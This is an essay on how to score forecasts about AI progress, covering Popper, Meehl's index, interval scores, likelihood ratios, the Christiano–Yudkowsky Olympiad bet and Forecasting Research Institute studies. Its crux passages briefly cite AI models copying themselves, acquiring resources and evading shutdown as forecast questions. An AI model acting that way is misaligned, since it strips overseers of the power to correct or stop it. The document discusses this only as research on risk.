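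For Popper, a theory earns credit, which he called corroboration, by surviving a test that it could easily have failed, and not just by being improbable. One of his examples is Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight, which Arthur Eddington's expeditions checked during the solar eclipse of 1919. The risk depends on how unlikely the prediction was given what people already knew, which Popper called background knowledge. As a result becomes part of that knowledge, repeating the test becomes less risky.

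He was also cautious about putting numbers on content, and preferred to compare statements when one follows from the other. "All planets move in circles" is riskier than "All planets move in ellipses" because a circle is a kind of ellipse, so any orbit that refuted the second claim would also refute the first. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" is riskier still. A forecast can therefore gain content by becoming more precise or by covering more cases. "Every model that OpenAI releases next year will score at least 90% on this benchmark" has more content than the same forecast with 80%, or the same forecast about only one of the models.

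The method can't compare a forecast about a benchmark with one about unemployment, because neither follows from the other. Comparing them requires a probability for each, which a naive baseline or a prediction market can supply. The same probability can be used to calculate both Popper's measure of content and the gain in bits over a baseline. If the baseline gives an event a 20% chance, a flat assertion that it will happen has a content of 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The forecaster gains log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits, if the event happens, and has an infinite loss if it doesn't.

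### Six ways to make a prediction safe

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected dozens of public statements about the future of AI and graded those whose deadlines had passed. Several are confident predictions with very little content, or content that nobody can check. This commonly happens in six ways.

- The forecaster uses "could" or "may". Elon Musk said in 2025 that digital superintelligence "may happen this year", and no event could have refuted that. He added that otherwise it would come "next year for sure", which is a real forecast and falls due at the end of December 2026.
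- The forecaster gives no date. Asked in effect when the AI bubble would burst, the AI researcher François Chollet replied that what cannot go on forever eventually stops. However long the boom lasts, "eventually" still covers the future. Popper's example of such a claim is that some sequence of Latin verses summons the Devil if recited in the right way. Finding the verses would prove it, but no number of failed recitals would refute it.
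- The date is distant. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, expects robots the size of molecules to enter people's brains in the 2030s. The claim has plenty of content, but nobody can mark it wrong until 2040. A long window also makes an event more likely. Something with a 10% chance each year has a 79% chance of happening within 15 years, so the content of forecasting it drops from 0.9 to 0.21.
- The threshold is low. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. Almost any new result would qualify.
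- The forecaster doesn't name a measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He gave a number and a deadline, but left open whose code he meant and how to count it. Taylor marked the forecast "false in the relevant sense" and rejected the number of lines as a measure. Someone who counted lines at a single company might have marked it true.
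- The forecast is already true. Anyone who predicted in June 2026 that METR's 80% time horizon would pass three hours by the end of the year was describing the past, because it had done so in May.

A forecaster who is unsure can avoid the faults on this list by giving a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. No o-series model solved one, so McLau's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. "An o-series model could solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025" would have conveyed much the same hope with no risk of a penalty.

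### Rewriting a vague prediction

The table starts with a typical vague prediction and removes the same faults one at a time until the prediction could clearly fail.

| Version of the prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| AI could soon work on its own for long periods. | None |
| AI will soon work on its own for long periods. | None, because "soon" never runs out |
| By the end of 2027, AI will work on its own for long periods. | None that everybody would accept, because people disagree about what counts as long |
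| By the end of 2027, METR will have reported an 80% time horizon of at least 2 hours. | None, because METR had already reported more than 3 hours in May 2026 |
| By the end of 2027, METR will have reported an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours. | No report of 40 hours or more by the deadline |
| At the end of 2027, the longest 80% time horizon that METR has reported will be between 40 and 160 hours. | A longest reported horizon outside that range |

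The fourth version is as safe as the first, even though it gives a date, a measure, a number and an organisation that will settle the question. Precise wording helps only if the result might fall short of the threshold.

The final version rules out a great deal but still agrees with the default trend. Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubling every four months gives about 95 hours at the end of 2027, well inside the range. Popper's view and the view that a forecast must beat a baseline therefore judge this forecast differently. It takes a considerable risk, because progress could slow down or speed up, but someone could have made an equally risky forecast by extrapolating the trend in a spreadsheet.

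Adding a rule for resolving the forecast if METR stops publishing the figure or changes its method, and a probability, would make the forecast easier to grade. If the forecaster gives the range a 70% chance, no single result can refute the forecast, but a scoring rule can grade it along with other forecasts.

In 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. The forecast was almost specific enough, but it left out the success rate. METR's 80% time horizon in May was well short of eight hours, but a model's 50% time horizon is longer, so the forecast might fail at 80% and come true at 50%.

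Forecasters may complain that a rewritten prediction is no longer what they meant. Someone could be right that AI will soon do long projects unaided but wrong about METR's number, because METR's tasks differ from the work they had in mind. That is a reason to choose the measure carefully or to name several. If no measure would do, it's hard to see what the original prediction committed its author to.

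### Hit rates without probabilities

Many predictions that could be proved wrong turn out to be wrong. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false or mostly false. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he and Miles Brundage had drawn up. The sample is not representative of forecasters in general, because Taylor chose the predictions for convenience and people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress.

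The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has a longer and more systematic record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them with a short justification for each verdict. The wording of the predictions never changes after publication. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

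The treatment of partial hits matters more than these totals suggest. The report grades a prediction as partial if it was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The ten predictions made in 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if they get half credit. The report's staff decide which of their own misses deserve half credit, and they advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

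Most of the predictions avoid all six ways of being safe. They name an event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year. Some failed only because the event happened after the deadline. In 2023 the report predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It graded this as a miss a year later, though spending afterwards passed that threshold. The report defends the strict deadline by saying "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", which is Popper's point about dates.

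It also argues that 50% is the wrong standard because most of the predictions concern unusual events, and forecasting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". This is a fair defence of a 48% hit rate, but the report gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how good the rate is. If a sensible outsider would have given each event a 20% chance, about 14 hits were expected, and 33 is an excellent result. If the outsider would have said 60%, about 41 were expected, and 33 is worse than expected.

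Nor can anyone check the forecasters' calibration, because the published record would look the same whether they privately gave every prediction a 50% chance or a 90% chance. Counting partials as misses, their Brier score would be 0.25 at 50%, and their confidence would have been about right. At 90%, their score would be 0.43, and they would have been badly overconfident. Readers also can't tell from the record whether the forecasters were surer of the predictions that came true.

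The same problem affects comparisons between topics. In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, the report scored 75% on the AI industry and 38% on geopolitics, with partly correct predictions counted as half. The forecasters may know more about companies than about governments, or their questions about companies may have been easier. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only ten predictions about the industry and four about geopolitics.

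### Credit for a near miss

Giving half credit to a forecast that nearly came true is crude. If the result is 78, a forecaster who said 65–75 has arguably shown more understanding than one who said 50–90, although only the vaguer forecast was right. Popper also allowed for near misses, arguing that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another, and that a theory with wrong numbers is better if its numbers are nearer the true ones.

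The psychologist Paul Meehl tried to measure this kind of credit. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), he imagined a theory of the weather. Nobody is impressed if it correctly predicts that it will rain sometime next April. People take notice if it correctly predicts which five days will have rain, and they take it very seriously if it also gets the millimetres right on each day. Without the theory, such a match would be what Meehl called a "damn strange coincidence".

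In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Meehl complained that psychologists make predictions that rule out too little. Physicists usually predict a number, so better instruments make their theories easier to refute. Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. As their studies become more sensitive, the chance of finding some difference in the predicted direction approaches a half, even if the theory is worthless. "The next model will beat the current one" has the same weakness, made worse because AI companies seldom release a flagship model that scores lower than the last one. A larger benchmark makes the prediction even safer, since it can detect a smaller improvement.

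Meehl proposed an index of corroboration that depends on the *Spielraum*, the range of results that seemed possible beforehand. Nalborczyk explains the index step by step in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*.

index = closeness × intolerance

closeness = 1 − (distance from the result to the nearest edge of the forecast range) / *Spielraum*

intolerance = 1 − (width of the forecast range) / *Spielraum*

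The distance is zero if the result falls inside the range. A single-number forecast that is exactly right scores 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, the forecast "above zero" covers half the *Spielraum*, so it can score at most 0.5, which fits Meehl's low opinion of such predictions.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40 out of 100. The best score can't fall, so the *Spielraum* is the 60 points from 40 to 100. One forecaster predicts 50–90, another predicts 65–75, and the result is 78. The wide forecast contains the result, so its closeness is 1. Its intolerance is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33, and its index is 0.33. The narrow forecast misses by three points, so its closeness is 1 − 3/60, or 0.95. Its intolerance is 1 − 10/60, or 0.83, and its index is 0.79. A forecast that the score will go up covers all 60 points, so its index is 0.

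Statisticians have another way to grade ranges, the interval score. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes it as the sum of two penalties, one for the width of the range and one for missing:

interval score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the result misses the range)

Here α is the probability the forecaster assigns to outcomes outside the range, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome misses the range adds 10 to the score. The wide forecast scores 40 for its width. The narrow forecast scores 10 for its width and 30 for its miss, also 40 in total. Meehl's index is more than twice as high for the narrow miss as for the wide hit, but their interval scores are equal.

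Two further forecasts for the same benchmark make the difference clearer.

| Forecast (result: 78) | Closeness | Intolerance | Meehl's index (higher is better) | Interval score at 80% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–90 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 40 |
| 65–75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 40 |
| 65–78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 13 |
| Exactly 41 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 370 |

Raising the top of the narrow range from 75 to 78, so that it just includes the result, slightly lowers Meehl's index but improves the interval score from 40 to 13. A forecast of exactly 41, which amounts to predicting almost no change, beats the correct wide forecast on Meehl's index but does terribly on the interval score.

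The two measures penalize misses differently. In the interval score at 80%, missing by one more point adds ten times as much to the penalty as widening the range by one point. Widening an end therefore improves the expected score whenever the result has more than a 10% chance of lying beyond it. The best range leaves out 10% at each end, which is the forecaster's honest 80% range, so the score is proper.

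Meehl's index penalizes an extra point of width and an extra point of error almost equally. Trimming a point from the range always adds 1/60 to the intolerance, and it takes 1/60 from the closeness only if the result lies beyond the end that moved. For at least one end, the chance of that is at most a half, so trimming there raises the index on average until the range shrinks to a single number. A forecaster who wanted the highest index would therefore never admit any uncertainty. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, found the same bias in simulations, where the precision of a prediction affected the index far more than its accuracy did.

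Meehl wanted to use his index, which he regarded as rough and tentative, to appraise scientific theories by their average score over many experiments. A scientist can't freely narrow a prediction that follows from a theory, but AI forecasters usually choose their own ranges, so the index would push them towards false precision.

The interval score requires forecasters to state how confident they are. If both forecasters had offered 50% ranges, each point of a miss would add only 4 to the score, and the narrow forecast would have the better score, 22 against 40. With 90% ranges, each point would add 20, and the narrow forecast would have the worse score, 70 against 40. This is reasonable, because a result of 78 should count less against someone who was 50% sure of 65–75 than against someone who was 90% sure.

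Meehl's *Spielraum* corrects a weakness of the interval score. The interval score is in the units of the thing measured, so a score of 40 points on a benchmark can't be compared with one of 40 hours of time horizon. Meehl argued that people should judge an error against the *Spielraum*, the range of values that seemed reasonable. An error of a thousand miles, for example, is huge for the distance between two cities but tiny for the distance to another star.

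Somebody has to choose the *Spielraum*, and the choice changes the index. Using the whole scale from 0 to 100 instead of the 60 open points raises the wide forecast's index from 0.33 to 0.60 and the narrow one's from 0.79 to 0.87. For time horizons, the result also depends on the unit. Suppose results from 2 to 128 hours seem possible and a forecaster says 4–16 hours. The forecast covers about a tenth of the *Spielraum* if we count in hours, but a third if we count in doublings (two out of six). Popper warned that any numerical measure of content depends on how people choose to measure the quantity, and that logic can't settle the choice. Counting in doublings is sensible for a measure that grows by doubling, but the forecaster and the grader need to agree on it in advance.

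### The objection from lucky guesses

If content is what matters, a random but specific guess should be worth a great deal. Suppose someone draws a card at random from a set numbered 151 to 200, gets 171, and forecasts that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be exactly 171 at the end of 2026. If all fifty numbers seem equally likely, the forecast has a 2% chance of being right and a content of 0.98. Random guesses also score well on Meehl's index. In the benchmark example, a number drawn at random between 40 and 100 scores 0.73 on average, close to the careful forecaster's 0.79.

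Popper held that a prediction earns a theory credit only if it follows from the theory. He noticed that anyone can make a feeble theory testable by attaching some fantastic prediction to it. A theory that AI improves with computing power doesn't become more interesting because its author adds that a robot will win a marathon in June. The combined statement has more content, but a robot winning the marathon wouldn't be evidence about the effect of computing power.

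The credit therefore depends on the result being unlikely on background knowledge alone and likely under the theory. Suppose a forecaster works out from the growth of computing power that the top index score will be 171. That result has a 40% chance if the reasoning is sound and a 2% chance on background knowledge alone. A score of 171 is then twenty times as probable if the reasoning is sound as it would be otherwise, a comparison that statisticians call a likelihood ratio. The person with the cards also had a 2% chance of a hit, but used no reasoning that a hit could support.

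Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches a similar position through the idea of a severe test. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if it fits the result and the test would very probably have given a result that fit less well had the claim been false. Here, the claim is that the forecaster understands AI progress. The forecast "AI will keep improving" doesn't test that claim, because it would have come true even if the forecaster had misunderstood AI progress.

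A correct guess of 171 passes a severe test if a single forecaster published it in advance, since someone without insight would have failed 98% of the time. But if fifty people each drew a different card, one of them was almost bound to be right, so picking out the winner afterwards doesn't show insight. For the test to be severe again, the winner would have to forecast something else, with a 2% chance of another lucky hit.

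## The view that a forecast must tell rival theories of AI progress apart

On the third view, a forecast is informative if its outcome would help people decide between rival theories of how AI advances. For example, some people expect steady gains and others expect sudden jumps, and both sides can point to past events that seem to support them. A forecast that both sides would have made can't help settle their disagreement, however precise or surprising it is.

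### Evidence as a ratio

Suppose that someone considers two theories, A and B, equally likely. If A is true, there is a 60% chance that the top score on some benchmark will pass 80 this year. If B is true, the chance is 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × (probability of the outcome under A / probability under B)

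The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose A and B start at even odds. If the score passes 80, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favor of A, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 75%. If the score falls short, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, and the probability of A drops from 50% to 33%. The first outcome gives 1.58 bits of evidence for A, and the second gives 1 bit for B. A forecaster's gain over a baseline is calculated the same way, with the baseline in place of the rival theory. The ratios multiply across independent questions, so the bits add.

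If two theories give an event the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change when it happens. Nobody therefore earns credit for forecasting that "AI will keep improving", which is close to certain on almost any theory. A bold forecast can also fail to separate the theories. If the default trend gives an event a 20% chance and theories A and B both give it 70%, both score 1.8 bits better than the trend when the event happens, but the result doesn't show which of them is better.

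### The Olympiad bet

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the dangers of AI, were arguing about how AI would progress. Christiano expects gradual improvement, with each system somewhat better than the last, while Yudkowsky expects some abilities to arrive suddenly. They looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which Christiano wrote in February 2022, describes the resulting bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems, and about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

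Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the human time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He had revised his first guesses considerably after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky had given at least 16% to a slightly looser event, that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, and Christiano decided to treat this as exactly 16%. Christiano gave about 20% to a bronze or silver medal, and said that neither would earn Yudkowsky any credit unless Yudkowsky also staked a prediction on them. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard in July 2024, which earned Yudkowsky no credit under these terms.

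On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the students. It had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and Manifold's market on the question resolved yes.

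Christiano's second prediction went better for him. He gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, which under his rule was usually the sixth. OpenAI's model solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. But Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that event, so there was no ratio to calculate and neither of them scored.

### How much one medal proves

Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he gained log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, when it happened. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or 0.13 bits. The second figure is much smaller because both men thought a gold unlikely, so a failure would have been little evidence of who was right.

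Suppose the two had gone on to disagree in the same way about many independent events, and that 16% was the correct figure. The average evidence for Yudkowsky would be

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.1312 = 0.0498 bits per question

Odds of 20 to 1 in his favour require log₂(20), or 4.32 bits, which would take about 87 questions. If 8% were correct, reaching the same odds for Christiano would take about 106.

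Larger disagreements tell the theories apart much faster. Christiano compared the bet with one in which he had given a probability of one third and Yudkowsky two thirds. Yudkowsky would still have gained 1 bit if the event happened, but Christiano would have gained 1 bit if it didn't. About 13 such questions would be enough. Christiano said he would have preferred a bet in which his own probability was closer to 50% and Yudkowsky's was the more unusual one.

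Christiano and his readers also disagreed about what observers should do with the bit. Taken literally, it means that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, and Christiano's post originally said so. One commenter replied that a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He wrote that the bet compared two people's judgement after a few hours' thought, while observers wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

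The bet was a poor test of gradualism. Christiano said in advance that it would show little about extending trends, because there was hardly a trend to extend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He saw it mainly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The 1 bit is real evidence, but most of it supports Yudkowsky's estimate of how hard Olympiad problems are for machines.

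A likelihood ratio also compares only the theories included in it. Soon after Christiano's post, a trader on Manifold pushed the market's price down from 58% to 40%. Someone who copied that 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky, who won the bet with a lower probability, and 2.3 bits better than Christiano.

### Who gets credit for a smooth trend

The Olympiad question was a substitute for a larger disagreement that the two men had tried and failed to turn into bets. In a written debate in September 2021, they argued about what gradualism predicts in advance and whether its supporters deserve credit when things go on as usual.

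Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in one field after another, and to pass human performance at a speed people could measure. He expected the world economy to double over a complete four-year period before the first single year in which it doubled. He thought jumps could happen where little money had been spent, as when work on Go programs moved from lone programmers to the large company that produced AlphaGo, but that they would become rare as investment grew. For example, he thought Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code, might start below $10 million a year in value and then roughly double every year.

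Christiano complained that Yudkowsky made no comparable commitment. He argued that someone who thinks anything could happen with Codex ought to be surprised each time the boring thing happens. He accepted that the two theories might agree on everything observable until very late. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim that past events had vindicated his own theory or counted against Christiano's.

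Yudkowsky answered that gradualism, as its supporters state it, rules out too little. A nuclear pile does almost nothing when each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, but starts a growing chain reaction at 1.001. A nearly critical pile existed about an hour before the first critical one. Anyone looking back at a sudden development can find such precursors and call the history continuous. The forecast "Before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have very powerful AI" would therefore come true even if events went as he feared.

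He also denied that ordinary years were evidence against his view. He expected world output to stay on trend until a sudden catastrophe, because regulation and slow adoption would keep early AI from changing the economy much. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if most programmers were using it after two. In his view, the people who had been surprised were those who expected smooth progress and then saw AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

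Likelihood ratios settle part of this argument. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected normal economic growth in the near term, so another year of it doesn't favor either view. Codex revenue could. If Christiano gives 60% to revenue roughly doubling, and Yudkowsky spreads his probability so widely that he gives the same outcome 30%, then a doubling is 1 bit of evidence for Christiano's view. He is right that a vague forecast should lose ground to a more specific one that comes true, but calculating how much requires a stated probability from both sides, and Yudkowsky didn't give one.

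Evidence from routine predictions also builds up slowly. Suppose a gradualist gives 90% to a measure staying close to its trend this year and a believer in jumps gives it 80%. An ordinary year then provides 0.17 bits of evidence for the gradualist's view, and a break in the trend provides 1 bit for the other, so it takes about six ordinary years to offset one break. Christiano similarly wrote that he didn't think "worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

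The two men also looked for larger disagreements. Yudkowsky had listed several things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly collect on such a bet until the world was about to end. They also searched for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

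A forecast can still earn credit from a third party even if no rival theory opposes it. Christiano predicted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose ground to other companies that profit from AI. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, but he said a wise reader should be impressed if Christiano beat the stock market. Christiano admitted he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and his other chip shares rose 50%.

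### Searching for questions that divide people

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such disagreements systematically. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) expected the first AI gold medal at the Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. The two groups disagreed far more about whether AI would wipe out humanity. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, a study that opponents carried out together under agreed rules (an adversarial collaboration).

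The researchers recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The participants read each other's arguments, held video calls and could summarise the other side's case well. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned experts. Several of the concerned experts attributed the change to the public reaction to AI that spring, not to the discussions.

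The researchers also asked the participants for cruxes, events whose outcome would change their minds, most of which had to resolve by 2030. For each crux, they collected the probability that it would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did, then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. They then measured each crux in two ways.

*Value of information* is the expected change in one person's belief, which they calculate with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

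value = P(crux) × divergence if it happens + P(no crux) × divergence if it doesn't

In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance to AI showing by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if not, it falls to 15.7%. The divergences between her new and original estimates are 0.026 and 0.009 bits, and their average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her 0.72 bits, so the crux provides about 2% of the maximum. For the median participant, the best single question provided about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% in the sceptical group.

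*Value of discrimination* is how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. It is positive if the answer should bring them closer together and negative if it should push them apart. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by about one percentage point, or 5%. Most of that narrowing comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if nobody finds these abilities. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

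These measures show how far an answer would move beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. A likelihood ratio between the groups shows which group forecast the crux better, and it can be large even when both measures are small. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of a positive finding on the METR question, and the median sceptic gave 1%. A positive finding would be 4.6 bits of evidence for the concerned group's forecast, and a negative one would be 0.4 bits for the sceptics' forecast. If 25% were the right probability, about five such questions would produce a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 between the groups, compared with 87 questions like the Olympiad bet.

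An even clearer example is whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment by 2030. The median forecast was 80% in the concerned group and 10% in the sceptical group. Yet the question had no value of information for the median person in either group, meaning the answer would not change their view of extinction risk. The answer will show which side understood AI policy better, so whether the question is a good one depends on which theory people want to test.

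The participants who were less worried about AI sometimes expected it to achieve more. One question asked whether, by 2030, an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant 10%, so a yes would be 1 bit of evidence for the sceptics' view, as much as the gold was for Yudkowsky's. The participants spent only about ten minutes on each forecast of this kind.

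The small effect of the 2030 questions fits the groups' longer-term views. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A forecast about 2030 can do little to distinguish theories that diverge so late. The groups also disagreed about which evidence mattered. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

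In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether interviews could produce better forecasting questions. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to name plausible events that would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and said how it would change their own extinction estimate. For comparison, they did the same for the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms.

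Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than all ten of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The most informative interview question, on AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding ineffectually, provided 6.3% of the maximum value of information. The most informative popular question, on whether researchers would succeed in making highly advanced AI safe, provided 0.28%. The popular questions were more often about the speed of AI progress and less often about the harm AI might do.

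Those results come from eight people who considered extinction very unlikely and were predicting how their own views would change. Nobody knows yet whether people update as they say they will, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking once the 2030 questions resolve. Their method still exposes a weakness in ordinary tournaments, which tend to use questions that many people find interesting. Such questions can have uncertain answers without bearing on any theory forecasters disagree about.

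### Loose theories and hindsight

The weak point of this approach is that theories of AI progress are seldom precise enough to yield probabilities. "Progress is gradual" doesn't imply 8% for an Olympiad gold, and Christiano's figure came from studying old problems. A different gradualist might have said 30% and beaten Yudkowsky. People can also adjust a loose theory after the event, since a gradualist can find a precursor to any jump and a believer in jumps can call any quick improvement a jump. By the time AI won the gold, a commenter on the bet admitted losing track of which models of progress had produced the disagreement.

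One reply is to score only what people stated beforehand, and to ask them how they would interpret the result as well as how likely it is, as Christiano did. He wrote that an AI gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise of AI to overwhelming power, from 30% to 50%. This implies he considered a gold 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not. Given his overall forecast of 8% for a gold, its probability was roughly 13% in a world heading for a hard takeoff and 6% in any other. He had drawn two usable probabilities from a vague theory, and because he had stated his interpretation beforehand, he could not decide in July 2025 that the gold was irrelevant.

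Such conditional forecasts also help people compare theories before any outcome is known. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* asked everyone what different events would imply for the same final question. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests also borrowing another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Two people who use the same breakdown but reach different answers can then see which step they disagree on. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends the approach for long-run questions that markets can't forecast well.

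The other reply is that a theory which accommodates every result scores worse than a stricter theory that gets the result right, provided the loose theory's supporters divide their probability among its versions in advance. Suppose a benchmark score could land in any of ten equal bands, and a loose theory has one version for each. If its supporters have no reason to prefer any version, they give each band 10%. A stricter theory gives 60% to one band and about 4% to each of the other nine. If the score lands in the favoured band, the stricter theory outscores the loose one by 2.6 bits, even though the loose theory also allowed for that band. If it lands elsewhere, the loose theory outscores the stricter one by 1.2 bits. The loose theory is scored on the 10% its supporters assigned in advance, even if they say afterwards that they had always favoured the version that came true.

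## The view that following the trend is already informative

Under the three views so far, a forecaster who only extends a trend earns little credit. Their skill relative to the trend is zero by definition, and anyone with a spreadsheet could have produced the same numbers. These forecasters can reply that experts in several fields have tried and failed to beat simple rules. They can add that predicting an AI trend will continue often means disagreeing with most people.

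### Simple rules against experts

By the late 1970s, economists had models that explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and expected inflation. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, compared three of them with the rule that the rate will stay where it is. They fitted each model to data from March 1973 to November 1976 and forecast the dollar up to twelve months ahead against the mark, the yen, the pound and a basket of currencies. They then refitted the models and forecast again with each added month of data, through June 1981. They also gave the models the actual later values of the money supplies, incomes and other inputs, which no real forecaster has.

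In the main comparison, none of the three models beat a forecast of "no change" at any horizon. In a version that used price levels instead of money supplies, the typical error in forecasting the dollar–mark rate a year ahead was 13% for "no change" and 15% to 18% for the three models.

This is good evidence for "no change" but not for following trends. Meese and Rogoff also tried continuing each currency's average past drift, which did slightly better than "no change" for the pound at six and twelve months and much worse for the yen. "No change" wasn't accurate either, typically missing the yen by 18% a year ahead. Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, add that the result holds only if forecasts are judged solely by the size of their errors. "No change" gives a trader no forecast of whether a currency will rise or fall.

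The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested rules that do extend recent changes. His 2005 book reports a study that ran for almost 20 years. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the experts divided ten points among them. The experts barely did better than giving every outcome the same chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent changes.

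*Book review expert political judgment* (2019) quotes Tetlock's finding that the best human forecasters could hardly predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while a family of statistical models averaged 47%. Those models are more elaborate than a straight trend line because they estimate from past data how a quantity depends on its earlier values. The 47%, the study's best-known number, is therefore little evidence of how well extending a straight line would work.

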